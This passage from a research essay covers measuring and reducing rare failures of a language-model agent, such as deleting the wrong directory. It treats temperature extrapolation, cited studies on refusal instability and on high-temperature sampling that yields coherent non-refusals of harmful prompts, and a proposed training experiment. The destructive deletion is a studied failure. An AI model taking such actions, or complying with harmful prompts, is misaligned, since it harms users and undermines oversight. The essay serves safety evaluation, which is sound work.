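An outside auditor may have no access to the model's probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare failures from prompts and responses alone. They search through increasingly severe thresholds and multiply the shares of cases that pass each one, so three thresholds with a 10 percent pass rate give an estimate of one in a thousand. But they vary the prompts and use greedy decoding, so they don't measure failures caused by random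 sampling. They also describe their results as reference measures under an artificial distribution of prompts, not as failure rates in deployment.

### Extrapolating from higher temperatures

A cheaper idea is to count failures at several raised temperatures and extend the trend down to 1. For one decision with fixed logits, the log-odds of C against A follow a straight line when plotted against 1/T:

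| Temperature | 1/T | Log-odds of C against A | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | −7 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | −9.33 | 1 in 11,300 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −14 | 1 in 1.2 million |

Without sampling noise, a line through the first two points would predict the third exactly, but extrapolation amplifies the noise. The prediction is three times the value at 1.5 minus twice the value at 2. With 100,000 samples at each temperature, the tester would see about 8 wrong deletions at 1.5 and 74 at 2, and the 95 percent interval for the prediction would extend by a factor of roughly nine in each direction. The prediction is useful for judging the order of magnitude and takes far fewer samples than counting at temperature 1, but it can't reliably detect a tenfold improvement.

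The line also bends if there are several dangerous commands of different rarity. Adding the 1,100 hypothetical commands with logits of −28 from the earlier example to C gives combined log-odds relative to A of −6.31 at temperature 2 and −9.24 at 1.5, so the line predicts −15.1 at temperature 1. The true value is −14.0, so the predicted odds are about a third of the actual odds. If the contexts and logits stay fixed, this kind of extrapolation from high temperatures always underestimates the odds of failure at lower ones, because the log of a sum of exponentials curves upward in 1/T.

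Over many steps, the trend can reverse, so that a failure becomes rarer as temperature rises. In the earlier example with junk tokens, the agent writes 50 clean tokens and then deletes the wrong directory about once in 1.3 million attempts at temperature 1, once in 11.5 million at 1.5, and less than once in 10³⁷ at 2. A line through the two higher temperatures would predict a probability far above 1 at temperature 1. Also counting wrong deletions that follow garbled text would avoid this, but the line would then mostly describe failures that the deployed agent never has.

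Whether a model refuses a harmful prompt can also vary between samples at ordinary temperatures. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, and another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose five answers did not all receive the same label.

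| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Decisions became less stable as the temperature rose, but full compliance was lowest, at 3.0 percent, at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that some answers may have become too incoherent to help with the harmful request, though the study didn't test this. Some of the instability comes from the measurement, since labels changed even under greedy decoding and the study's two judging models agreed on only 89 percent of answers. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a less stable agent must also be more harmful.

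In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled seven models on 2,650 prompts at higher temperatures, using truncation to limit garbled text, and separated coherent answers from incoherent ones. At temperature 2, the models still gave coherent refusals to an average of 91.9 percent of the prompts they refused under greedy decoding. Depending on the model, 14.5 to 38.2 percent of those prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. High temperature can therefore uncover real failures, but a tester has to separate them from incoherent answers before fitting any trend.

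A tester can check an extrapolation by predicting the rate at an intermediate temperature and then measuring it. In the A/B/C example, a million decisions at temperature 1.25 should contain about 13 wrong deletions. A result far from 13 would show that the extrapolation is unreliable. The tester would need to repeat the check after training, because the penalties might change the agent differently in the contexts it reaches at each temperature.

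### An experiment that would answer the question

A researcher can test penalties at raised temperature using a failure that is too rare to show up in ordinary training but common enough to count in testing. It doesn't have to be as rare as one in a million. Suppose a small open-weight agent clears build files in a disposable environment and deletes the wrong directory once in 100,000 decisions. A training run of 20,000 decisions at temperature 1 would have an 82 percent chance of containing no wrong deletions. If only C's logit differs from the A/B/C example, the same run at temperature 2 would contain about 53 wrong deletions.

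The researcher would start from the same model each time and train it in several ways:

| Training | Source of the penalized failures | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Rollouts at temperature 1 | The baseline, which rarely finds the failure |
| Matched | Rollouts at temperature 2 | Whether improving the hot policy also improves the deployed one |
| Uncorrected | Rollouts at temperature 2 | Whether a much stronger push on rare actions helps or does damage |
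| Weighted | Rollouts at temperature 2 | Whether less noise helps when the average update is the same as in ordinary training |
| Targeted | A proposal trained to find low rewards, as in RePULSe | Whether a selective search works better than heat |

Each raised-temperature rule also needs a version with the task reward but no penalty for wrong deletions. Without it, the researcher could mistake a general effect of training at a raised temperature, such as larger logits, for an effect of the penalty.

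Equal sampling means that each method generates the same number of tokens, including those used to train the proposal. The learning rates can differ. The uncorrected rule would push down C's logit hundreds of times as hard as the weighted rule, so a shared learning rate would probably be too high for one or too low for the other. A comparison is fairer if every method gets the same amount of tuning on separate tasks.

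Each method also needs several training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the same ordinary instructions, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, one version fulfilled 73 percent of harmful requests and another 82 percent. If failure rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of a factor of two, five runs per method could detect a tenfold reduction, but a twofold reduction would require about 16.

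The main outcome is the wrong-deletion rate at temperature 1, on tasks not used in training. With five trained agents per method and a million test decisions from each, the researcher would expect 50 wrong deletions if training had no effect and 5 if it cut the rate tenfold. Measuring the rate at temperature 2 as well would show whether any improvement there carried over to temperature 1.

In the same test runs, the researcher would measure the training's side effects by recording how often the agent asks for confirmation, the entropy of its decisions, and how many tasks it completes. The comparison should also include the original model at a lower temperature, to show whether the training merely sharpened the distribution.

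The researcher should also test hazards that the penalties never covered. For example, they could penalize wrong deletions but not overwriting backups, then measure both. If overwriting also became rarer, the agent might have learned to be more cautious in general. If it became more common, the penalty might have shifted probability from deleting to overwriting. Some of these tests should use contexts where the dangerous command is already the most likely one, because sharpening the output distribution would make those failures more frequent.

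Running the experiment first on single decisions in recorded contexts and then on complete tasks would help explain a negative result. If the uncorrected rule reduced failures at the deployment temperature on single decisions but not on complete tasks, that would suggest the obstacle is the change of context over many steps. The researcher could then try raising the temperature only for the decision before the deletion. If the rule failed even on single decisions, the more likely causes would be the update rule or its tuning.

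The one-in-100,000 failure could also be used to check the estimators, since direct counting would give a reference rate for every trained agent. An estimator that reproduced the differences between training methods for this failure would be a better candidate for a second experiment at one in ten million, though it could still miss failures that only matter at the lower rate.
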